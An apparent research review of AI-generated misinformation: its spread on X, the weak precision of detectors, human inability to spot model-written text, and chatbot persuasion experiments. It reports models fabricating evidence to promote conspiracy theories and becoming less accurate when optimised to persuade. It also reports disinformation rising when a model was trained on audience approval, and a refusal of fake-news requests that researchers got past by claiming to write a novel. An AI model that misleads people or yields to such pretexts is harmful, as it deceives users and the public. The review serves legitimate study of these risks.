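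This shows that the model can tell clear cases apart, but not that its ratings are at the right level, because a model that rated every post too low would still put most pairs in the right order. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma 3 could both pass this test even if one rated 45% of AI-generated posts as highly believable and the other rated 6%. The coders also saw no posts rated medium for believability or harm, although medium believability is the level with the clearest drop in reposts.

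Both models may have underestimated believability because their instructions said that every post had been flagged as misleading, a warning that X users don't get until the note appears. Once you know that a claim is false, it is hard to judge how convincing it would be to someone who doesn't. But the seven outside raters in the 2023 study also knew or could guess that the tweets were misleading, and they still rated even the supposedly implausible ones above the midpoint for believability. The warning alone therefore doesn't explain Gemma 3's low ratings.

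The gap between the models' ratings is a problem for anyone building a filter. An AI company that held back every output rated highly believable would stop nearly half of posts like these using one model's ratings, and about one in seventeen using the other's. It could instead send a fixed number of the highest-scoring outputs to reviewers, so the overall level of the scores would matter less. But that requires a finer scale than low, medium and high, and the models would still have to rank the outputs in the same order.

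The findings on spread changed less in the revision. In the first version, AI-generated posts got 10.8% more reposts, 34.2% more likes and 10.3% more views after controls. The revised figures for reposts and views are close to these, even though the first model did not control for topic, tone, believability or harm.

The raw averages were less stable across versions. Before any controls, AI-generated posts had 8% more views in the first version and 40% more in the revision. The difference in follower counts reversed. In the first version, accounts that published AI-generated posts had fewer followers on average, 586,000 against 951,000. In the revision they have more, though its abstract still says that such posts come more often from smaller accounts. A few celebrity accounts can shift an average this much, and in the first version the standard deviation of follower counts in the AI group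 was 13 times the mean. Platforms should therefore be wary of treating a high or low follower count as a sign of AI-generated deception.

### The test that nobody has run

These results don't show whether believable or harmful posts spread differently when the content is made with AI. The revised model has one coefficient for AI origin and separate ones for believability and harm, so it assumes that a high harm rating changes reposts by the same percentage whether or not a post was identified as AI-generated. About 93% of the posts were not, so the percentages in the table above mostly describe those posts.

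In the first version of their paper, Drolsbach and colleagues ran separate regressions for AI-generated posts and for the other posts. The results were similar, but the models left out believability and harm.

The missing test needs interaction terms, like the one that Drolsbach and Pröllochs used for tweets that were both believable and harmful. With yes-or-no ratings, the equation would be:

log(expected reposts) = b₀ + b₁AI + b₂Believable + b₃Harmful + b₄(AI × Believable) + b₅(AI × Harmful) + controls

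The effect of harm is b₃ for posts outside the AI group, where AI is 0 and both interaction terms disappear, and b₃ + b₅ for AI-generated posts. If b₄ and b₅ are close to zero and the estimates are precise, believability and harm have about the same effects whether or not AI made the content. With three levels for each rating, the model needs four interaction terms, two for believability and two for harm.

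The later study's coefficient for high harm is 0.397. If b₅ for high harm were −0.397, the two would cancel out, and very harmful AI-generated posts would get as many reposts as similar AI-generated posts of low harm. For the very harmful posts to get 41% fewer reposts, as found in 2023, b₅ would have to be about −0.93.

The existing data are sufficient to detect effects of that size, at least for believability. About 6% of the 6,024 AI-generated posts, roughly 360, are highly believable. The standard error of the AI coefficient for reposts is 0.021. Standard errors scale with the inverse square root of the number of posts, so 360 posts would give a standard error of roughly 0.09. That is small enough to detect a tripling of reposts, and probably a 30% difference, but a 10% difference could easily be missed.

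A thorough version of the test would run the same equation for likes and views, since the sign of the harm effect already depends on the measure. It would also repeat the analysis with ratings from several models and a panel of people, because b₅ would be of little use for designing a filter if its sign changed with the rater. Adding a term for posts that are AI-generated, believable and harmful would test the most worrying combination directly, though the estimate might rest on very few posts.

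No replication seems to have appeared yet, but other researchers have collected suitable data. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) introduces a set of more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with their engagement counts, sorted into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned images and videos. Someone would still have to rate the posts for believability and harm. The closest study of another platform is *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025), which compares how image posts spread on Reddit when they are misinformation, AI-generated or both. It can show whether the combination affects spread differently from either alone, but its categories don't separate harmless fakes from dangerous ones.

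## AI images and videos among widely shared misleading posts

In *The spread of synthetic media on X*, Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) made an early count of AI images and videos on the platform. They searched Community Notes from December 2022 to September 2023 for phrases such as "deepfake" and "synthetic image", then checked the tweets by hand. This left 556 tweets (566 in the methods section) with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The average of about 2.7 million views per tweet is close to the 2.80 million that Drolsbach and colleagues later found for AI-generated posts.

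Most of the tweets seemed harmless or satirical. The most viewed were a picture of Elon Musk made with the image generator Midjourney (77 million views), an imaginary Netflix restaurant (69 million) and a picture of cats with a hidden message (61.7 million). These three drew roughly 14% of all views.

Corsi and colleagues did not rate harm, so "harmless" is only an impression. They sorted the tweets into political and non-political, but a non-political tweet can be harmful, such as a fake video of a doctor selling a useless cure, and a political one can be just an obvious joke about a president. Their figure of 14% for malicious fakes seems to be simply the share of tweets with political videos (58.2% of the 23.6% of tweets that had a video). Also, 89 of the 682 tweets that the search found were no longer online. If those were more harmful than the rest, the remaining sample looks less harmful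 than what people saw at the time.

Non-political tweets were also somewhat more likely to go viral. Corsi and colleagues call a tweet viral if its ratio of views to followers is at least ten times the median in their data, so a tweet from a small account can go viral with a modest number of views. Non-political tweets made up 64% of viral tweets and 59.3% of all tweets, so they were about 1.2 times as likely to go viral as political ones. If, say, 150 of the tweets were viral, chance alone would often move the non-political share by three or four points. Images and videos differed even less, with images making up 77% of viral tweets and 76.4% of all tweets.

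Tweets with political fakes had higher median views than those with non-political fakes, although slightly more non-political ones went viral.

### About a quarter of viral misleading images

*The Synthetic Media Shift* uses a far larger dataset, called CONVEX, with 66,135 pairs of a note and an image post and 86,131 of a note and a video post, collected up to January 2026. The researchers sorted the pairs into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned. A miscaptioned image is authentic but comes with a false story, such as a photograph of an old flood posted as today's.

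According to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Gemma 3 labelled 73.7% of the pairs on its own, and keyword rules helped with the rest. When the researchers checked 600 pairs by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI labels for images and 87% for videos.

Unlike the study by Drolsbach and colleagues, this study includes posts whose notes were never displayed. This makes the sample broader, but it also lets in notes that are wrong. The researchers instructed Gemma 3 to treat the note as the main evidence, so a real photograph could end up in the AI group if a contributor mistook it for an AI image.

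To decide which posts were viral, the researchers added up each post's reposts, likes and replies. A post counts as viral if its total is in the top 1% for that month among posts with the same type of media. They then calculated a "virality share" for each category:

virality share = category's share of viral posts ÷ category's share of all posts

A value of 1 means that the category is as common among viral posts as among posts in general. The averages of the monthly values were:

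| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

AI-generated images make up 16.3% of the misleading images in the data but about 25% of the viral ones (1.56 × 16.3%). AI-generated videos make up 12.8% of the videos and, by the same calculation, about 16% of the viral ones. Only 1% of posts count as viral, so an AI image had about a 1.56% chance of going viral, compared with 0.89% for other misleading images. Miscaptioned images still made up about 55% of viral images because they are much more common.

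These figures are approximate, because 1.56 is an average of monthly ratios while 16.3% is the share over the whole period. The monthly ratios are also based on very few posts. CONVEX has roughly 2,000 image entries a month, so only about 20 of them can be viral. If AI images went viral in proportion to their share, about three of those 20 would be AI, and a fourth would raise that month's ratio from 0.92 to 1.23. Still, AI images were over-represented in most months, which a few chance viral posts would not explain.

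The virality share doesn't account for who posted the image or what it was about. Controlling for such differences shrank the lead of AI-generated posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data, and would probably reduce the 1.56 too.

### Likes count for more than reposts

Posts usually get many more likes than reposts or replies, so a post can reach the top 1% mostly through likes. A high virality share therefore does not show that people reshared AI images more.

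*The Synthetic Media Shift* therefore also includes an engagement index, which compares reposts and replies with likes. The researchers take the logarithm of each count, so that a few enormous posts don't swamp the rest. They then express it as a number of standard deviations above or below that month's average. With all three counts in these units, the index is:

E = reposts + replies − 2 × likes

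Counting likes twice gives them the same weight as reposts and replies combined. A post scores 0 if it is average on all three counts or one standard deviation above average on all three. A post with average reposts and replies but likes one standard deviation above average scores −2.

AI-generated posts had lower median scores than miscaptioned posts for both images and videos. People seem to like an AI picture and scroll on, but they more often argue about or share a real photograph with a false story.

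However, a post can score low and still get more reposts than average. For example, a post that is 0.5 standard deviations above average in reposts, 0.3 in replies and 0.8 in likes scores −0.8. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, AI-generated posts likewise led in reposts, though by slightly less than in likes. The index also combines reposts with replies, so AI images might score low only because they give people little to argue about.

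The distinction matters because the 2023 finding was about retweets. A like doesn't pass a post on directly, although it may affect how X ranks the post. The virality share of 1.56 therefore doesn't show whether AI images set off more rounds of resharing. CONVEX records reposts separately, so anyone with the data could recalculate the virality share using reposts alone.

### Four fakes with very different effects

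None of these numbers measures damage. Some of the best-known fakes did almost none.

In March 2023, a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket spread from Reddit to Twitter. One tweet with the picture got 20.6 million views and 229,000 likes, according to the NZ Herald, while a tweet with AI images of Donald Trump being arrested got 6.4 million views and 40,000 likes. The journalism institute Poynter (2023) reported that the Pope picture fooled nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered an informal online poll, and that the Trump images fooled fewer people. The Pope picture also seems to have done little harm beyond embarrassing some people. The more believable and less harmful fake spread further, as one would expect from the 2023 study. But both examples are famous because they spread, so we can't use them to judge how far believable or harmful fakes usually spread.

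Two months later, a false photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon had a measurable effect with far fewer recorded views. BusinessToday (2023) reported that two tweets about it passed half a million views within a few hours. According to *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, fell about 0.3% while the photograph was circulating and recovered quickly once news spread that the photograph was a hoax. A researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat noted that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers, which suggested the image was AI-generated, but its origin remained unclear.

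The half-million figure understates the photograph's reach, because the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge also posted it. The photograph moved the market because traders saw it during trading hours and some presumably acted before anyone could check it. Its total reach mattered less, since another million views from people with no investments to sell would have added little.

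The most viewed of these fakes was a video of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline at night, which a TikTok user posted in July 2025 as if it were home security footage. It had more than 57 million views after one day, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (2025), and later more than 203 million, according to Government Technology's *What genre of fake AI videos is currently fooling the Internet?* Many viewers believed it. 404 Media's *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis of Confidence on TikTok* describes no consequence worse than a worry that people who fell for the rabbits could also fall for scams.

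The rabbits got about 400 times as many views as the two Pentagon tweets had in their first hours. On those counts, the rabbits would match the fake explosion in total harm if each view did, on average, one four-hundredth as much harm. Even that much harm per view seems unlikely.

Harmful fakes can also get very large audiences. Within about a week of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, AI-generated videos and satellite images of the war had drawn hundreds of millions of views, according to Copeland's BBC report, *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*. One video, which showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames, got tens of millions of views while residents and tourists were worrying about real drone and missile strikes on the city. Its audience was at least comparable to that of the Pope fake, and the people most likely to believe it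 had decisions to make about their safety.

Nobody has measured the damage from that video, and it would be much harder to measure than a dip in share prices. Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the BBC that such videos reduce people's trust in verified information and make it harder to document real evidence. X's chatbot, Grok, often identified a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real when users asked about it.

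PolitiFact reported that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth both spoke publicly about fake footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. According to The Decoder, AI images of the ship burning had spread after Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked it, while the US said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged.

X pays some users according to the engagement their posts get, so a dramatic fake could earn its creator money. During the first week of the war, X said it would temporarily suspend these payments to users who posted unlabeled AI videos of armed conflict.

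### AI fakes take longer to get a note

Contributors took longer to add notes to AI fakes than to miscaptioned posts. In the CONVEX data, the median AI image got its first note after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for a miscaptioned image. For videos, the figures were 11.3 and 9.1 hours. Notes take even longer to be displayed. The rabbit video may already have had tens of millions of views in the time it typically takes for a first note to be written.

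Raters agree more readily on notes about AI videos than on notes about miscaptioned ones. *The Synthetic Media Shift* reports that 36.2% of AI videos with notes got at least one that reached a verdict, compared with 29.5% of miscaptioned videos with notes. The verdict was also more often "Helpful" for AI videos. A study that keeps only posts with displayed notes, like that of Drolsbach and colleagues, will therefore overrepresent AI videos relative to all posts with notes.

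The researchers suggest that raters agree because AI videos still contain visible glitches, which are easier to verify than the date or place of a real recording. If so, the advantage will shrink as video generators improve.

### What automatic detectors catch

A platform could avoid the wait by running a detector on every image. The CONVEX study tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from X, half AI-generated and half authentic but miscaptioned. Three of the six, SPAI, RINE and B-Free, are specialised detectors, and the others are general-purpose models prompted to label each image as AI or real.

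In the table, the hit rate is the share of AI images that the detector flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of authentic images it flagged. The last column shows precision, the share of flagged images that are AI-generated, calculated for a collection in which 7.33% of all images are AI-generated.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision at a 7.33% AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
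| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 12% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 12% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 27.8% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 70.2% | 31.0% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 22% |

Drolsbach and colleagues found that 7.33% of misleading posts were AI-generated. At that share, 733 of 10,000 images would be AI-generated and 9,267 would not. A detector that, like GPT-5-mini, catches 55% of AI images and wrongly flags 15% of the others would flag 403 images correctly and 1,390 wrongly, so only about 22% of its flags would be right. In the researchers' test of GPT-5-mini, 78.6% of flags were right because half of the test images were AI-generated.

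Detectors also caught a smaller share of AI images over time. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the hit rate fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE, from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free, and from 82.2% to 62.2% for Gemma 3. Newer AI images were harder to recognise; false alarm rates stayed about the same, so the drop wasn't due to detectors flagging fewer images overall. Some of the older fakes may also have been in the training data of general-purpose models such as Gemma 3, which would inflate their early scores.

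Newer models raise fewer false alarms. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the photographs. Out of the same 10,000 images, it would flag 440 correctly and 145 wrongly, a precision of about 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught 40.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the photographs, so its precision would be about 65%.

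Part of this improvement comes from the choice of photographs. B-Free was in both tests, and its false alarm rate was 27.8% on CONVEX but 3.1% here. Yu and colleagues chose photographs with a documented source, such as a photographer's credit. The authentic images in CONVEX came from X posts and probably included many screenshots and low-quality copies, and Gemma 3 may have mislabeled some AI images as authentic. A platform's images look more like those in CONVEX, so precision on a platform could be well below 75%.

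Gemini also relied partly on clues around the image. Yu and colleagues had both the original file and a version cropped to the image itself for 126 of the fakes. Gemini detected 77.8% of these fakes in the uncropped files and 60.3% in the cropped versions. Cropping can remove watermarks and implausible captions, and anyone who wants to spread a fake can do it too.

Small edits were even harder to detect. In 17 of 20 pairs of a real photograph and an AI-edited version, most of the detectors accepted both as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors correctly told the two versions apart.

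Meta has reported much better results for its own detector, which runs on posts with more than 500 views, or millions a day. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a precision of 88.6% and a hit rate of 85.3% across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. But they built the test set the same way as the training data, largely by looking for terms such as "Midjourney" in posts and comments. If nobody had recognised a fake as AI, it could be labelled as real in the test set, and missing it would not lower the detector's score.

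In the feeds of new and occasional users, Meta used the detector to demote creators who posted a lot of AI content, but it exempted creators with high engagement. The amount of AI content a creator posts is a poor measure of deception, because AI art need not mislead anyone. Even a perfect AI detector would flag both the trampoline rabbits and the burning skyscraper, and it would not flag the miscaptioned photographs that make up more than half of the viral images in CONVEX.

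## False text written by language models on request

The data from X provide very little evidence about false text, because only about 13% of the AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had no image or video, and users seldom recognise text as machine-written. However, *Beyond speculation* (2025) found machine-written text in collections of real-world disinformation. The amount rose after the release of ChatGPT and varied widely between languages and platforms.

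Researchers studying how people react to false text have mostly had to produce it themselves. They ask a model for a false tweet, article or argument and show it to volunteers. Some researchers ask the volunteers whether a machine wrote the text, some whether it is true, and some whether they would share it, and the results differ depending on the question.

### Whether people can tell that a machine wrote it

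People mostly can't tell whether a tweet was written by a person or a language model, and this was already so with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, had GPT-3 write true and false tweets on 11 subjects, including vaccine safety, 5G and the flat Earth. They mixed these with real tweets to make a set of 220, and 697 people judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. Participants correctly identified 63% of the human tweets and 37% of GPT-3's, so they answered "human" 63% of the time whoever had written the tweet.

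*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found the same result for news. Its 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments by moving a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). The machine-written text came from six models, three of them small enough to run on a good home computer. Each model's average score fell between 44 and 55, and the score for human text was not significantly different.

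The study is weaker than its size suggests. About 98% of the texts came from models, so perhaps 46 of the judgments concerned human writing, and a comparison with so few could easily miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Each participant reportedly rated at least five texts, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is only 2.2 each. Still, the result agrees with *LLM or Human?* (2026), in which readers could not reliably pick out model-written research abstracts and tended to assume that a person had been involved.

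Knowing that an AI wrote a message may not protect people much. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment with AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, and 94.6% of them believed the label. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written moved views about one point less than those labelled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

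*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) seems to contradict this, because people in that study were less willing to believe or share posts they thought were AI-made. But they may have suspected AI because the posts looked implausible. The labelling experiment avoids this problem by assigning the labels. But it used policy arguments, which readers can weigh for themselves. Readers have to take a news report partly on trust, so a label might matter more for a false report.

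### Whether people believe it

Participants in a study by Spitale and colleagues recognised 92% of the false tweets written by people as false and 89% of those written by GPT-3, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was larger for accurate tweets. Participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's as accurate, compared with 72% of those written by people, perhaps because GPT-3's were easier to read. Participants knew they were taking a quiz about disinformation, so they probably made fewer errors than someone scrolling through a feed would.

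The result reversed with GPT-4, the next major version. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten written by GPT-4 and ten by people, without saying that any were false. Participants rated the human statements as accurate 49.6% of the time and GPT-4's 36.3%.

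The claims probably explain this better than the writing does. The researchers took the human statements from fact-checking websites and an earlier study. Fact-checkers tend to deal with falsehoods that already have an audience, such as a report that the US emergency agency had proposed martial law. GPT-4's statements were first attempts at a prompt that asked only for an incorrect statement about COVID-19. One said that the virus spreads only in cold or dry places.

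A model writes better false text when it starts from a real story. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o ten genuine articles about South Africa. They asked it to think of disinformation about the main figure in each and rewrite the article to match, keeping the tone and length. In one of the original articles, a police commissioner accused a minister of working with criminals. GPT-4o kept the accusation and added unnamed insiders who said the commissioner was bitter about missing a promotion.

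The 89 participants rated the fakes 3.37 on average and the genuine articles 3.27, on a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The gap of 0.1 means little with only 20 articles and two-thirds of the participants aged 18 to 24, but the participants clearly couldn't tell the two apart. Local knowledge didn't help. The error rates that Schlippe and colleagues report imply that South Africans trusted both kinds of article more, rating the fakes 3.49 and the genuine articles 3.41, while people from elsewhere rated them 3.19 and 2.92.

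Whether people believe a false text also depends on its subject and where it appears. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people trusted fake articles by AI and by humans about equally, but trusted those about gender more than those about climate change or vaccines. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), an experiment with 405 people, found that false medical claims seemed more credible as a chatbot's answer or a forum post than as a news article. A model that rates a claim's believability from its wording alone would miss that difference.

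### Whether people would share it

Bashardoust and colleagues also asked participants whether they would share each statement on social media. Participants said they would share 11.94% of GPT-4's statements and 11.59% of the human ones. The difference is not statistically significant, even though participants had believed GPT-4's statements much less often.

The correlation between believing a statement and being willing to share it was only 0.162, but people agreed to share so few statements that even a weak correlation can matter. If the relationship is linear, a statement rated one standard deviation more accurate would be about five percentage points more likely to be shared, or roughly 17% instead of 12%. This is in the same direction as the 2023 finding about believable tweets, but far smaller than a tripling. Other reasons for sharing could also matter a lot, which may be why people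 were about as willing to share GPT-4's statements despite finding them less believable.

Models overestimate how closely people's willingness to share a false claim follows their belief in it. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compared survey answers from real people with answers from models simulating the same people. In the models' answers, belief and sharing rose and fell almost together, much more so than in the human answers. An AI company that asks a model which falsehoods people will share may therefore get little more than another estimate of which ones they will believe.

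### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can also argue with one person at a time and answer their objections. The largest experiments on this are reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which made conversation 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the advantage was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

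Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in the US. The British study's very large sample makes it better evidence of how persuasive a conversation can be, but it is less useful for predicting the effect in practice, because participants were paid to take part and spent an average of nine minutes discussing politics with a machine.

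Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, with an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when simply told to be persuasive. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

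The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. The most persuasive combination made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average one made 5.6, with 16.0% inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one from the average version.

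The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the total number of claims, and once the researchers accounted for that total, having more inaccurate claims did not increase persuasiveness. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News. A model that has to produce 22 claims in a short chat presumably runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a small debate experiment, *Tailored Truths* (2025) found that a model became more persuasive when it used statistics fabricated to suit the opponent, though the experiment can't separate the effect of fabrication from the effect of tailoring.

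Political opinions usually have some true evidence on each side, but conspiracy theories mostly don't, which makes them a harder test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

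GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions and complied with 97% of requests to promote a theory. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because GPT-4o then failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. In conversations where it complied, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by selecting true facts that supported a misleading case, which checking individual claims would not catch.

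In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues compared four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Participants also drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The table shows the results when the models were instructed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief (points) | Change in share of people who would post in favour (percentage points) |
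|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | +4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly wrote arguments against the theory despite its instructions. Among the other three models, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief in the theory the most, which again suggests that a model can mislead people with few false claims. All four companies have since released newer models, so these differences may no longer hold.

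Costello and colleagues stress the last column. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for it produced no statistically significant increase. The researchers suggest that people are careful about what they say in public, even when they have privately changed their minds. The difference between the two directions is convincing, but the claim that promoting a theory hardly affects sharing is less so, because each group had only about 160 people and the result for Claude is compatible with anything from no increase to one of about 18 points. Even a nine-point increase in willingness to post a conspiracy theory would be a large effect on a real platform.

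The effect on the person in the conversation doesn't depend on sharing. An immediate correction brought belief below its starting level, but people who use such a chatbot outside an experiment don't usually get one.

### No joint ratings of believability and harm

Repeating the 2023 study with model-written text would require rating the same falsehoods for both believability and harm, and measuring their spread. No published study seems to have collected both ratings for texts known to come from a model.

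Drolsbach and colleagues have ratings of both believability and harm for about 760 AI-generated posts without media, but only because someone had recognised the AI content. *Beyond Belief* (2026) uses a model to score model-written falsehoods for credibility and for how likely people would be to share them. Its harm grades, however, apply to the replies of other AI models that had read the falsehoods. These replies were hard to grade, and two people working independently disagreed on 18 of 60 from one model. A survey of the field, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), finds that datasets of machine-written misinformation are still fairly scarce and are used mainly to test detectors.

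A rough version would take little work, because Bashardoust and colleagues published their 20 statements along with the data on belief and sharing. One of GPT-4's statements is that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, which could put people off vaccination, while the one about cold weather seems less dangerous. A panel could rate all 20 for harm in an afternoon, and anyone could then check whether participants had been less willing to share the harmful ones. With only 20 statements on one subject, the result would be preliminary.

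### Why requested falsehoods have no fixed profile

Even a large study of this kind would not show how harmful or believable model-written falsehoods are in general, because that depends on what people ask for. Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a false notice about the Northgate pharmacy's closing time, and another asks for one about an insulin recall. The model can write both in the same calm, official style, so the difference in harm comes entirely from the requests.

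Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, similarly separated the claim from the style. They extracted the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked three models to write up each claim twice, once as propaganda and once as an ordinary article. An automated detector, which agreed closely with human experts, classed 99% of GPT-4o's propaganda articles as propaganda and none of its ordinary ones. The figures were 99% and 24.5% for Mistral Small 3, and 77% and 14.4% for Llama 3.1. The models added loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear to whatever claim they received.

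The requester thus determines most of the harm by choosing the subject, and the model contributes fluency, detail and supporting arguments. Believability depends on both the subject and the writing. Good prose will not persuade many people that aliens have filled insulin vials with mind-control fluid, so a requester who wants to be believed has to choose a more plausible claim. The experiments on belief fit this division. GPT-4 did badly when it had to invent the falsehood, while GPT-4o did well when it had a real article to alter.

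The division is only approximate. When a request is vague, the model chooses the claim and so partly determines the harm. Models also add false claims that nobody asked for, as the British experiments showed. Refusals also affect which falsehoods get written. GPT-3 failed to produce disinformation in 22 of Spitale and colleagues' 102 attempts, and GPT-4o rejected Schlippe and colleagues' direct requests for fake news until they said they were working on a novel.

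The mix of text that an AI company's model produces depends on who is using it that week as well as on the model itself. If a group of users switches from requesting fake restaurant reviews to requesting fake drug recalls, the average harm of the false text rises at once, while its fluency stays the same.

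## Language models trained to win an audience's approval

If a company keeps training a model on whichever of the model's posts an audience prefers, the model will write more posts like those, and any distortions in them may become more common too, even if nobody asks for anything false. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulations of social media, sales and election campaigns.

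### How the training worked

For the social media simulation, El and Zou used 1,024 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail for training and another 1,024 for testing. They trained two small downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The model wrote two competing posts about each article, with instructions to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". Twenty simulated readers then saw both posts, but not the article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20, using descriptions of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader commented on the posts and picked the one they would "like".

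The post with more votes became a training example, and El and Zou discarded the other. Fine-tuning then made the winning posts, and the reasoning the model had written before them, more probable. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments, which might show it which parts of a post had worked. That version minimises this quantity:

loss = −log P(winning post | article) − sum over the 20 readers of log P(reader's comments | article, both posts)

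P is the probability the model assigns to a text, so the loss falls as the probabilities of the winning posts and the comments rise. The simpler version uses only the first term.

### Disinformation rose for Qwen and fell for Llama

El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on the test articles. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged which posts contained disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

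| Model | Readers | Trained on | Win rate | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Film characters | Winning posts | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Film characters | Posts and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Film characters | Winning posts | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Film characters | Posts and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | Winning posts | 52.4% | 2.70% | 2.38% |
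| Qwen | Demographic profiles | Posts and comments | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | Winning posts | 55.1% | 5.86% | 4.39% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | Posts and comments | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 7.5% engagement boost came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from the second row. The boost is the 7.5 points by which Qwen's win rate exceeded 50%. Readers who had to choose between two posts chose the trained model's somewhat more often, which does not mean its posts would get 7.5% more likes on a real platform.

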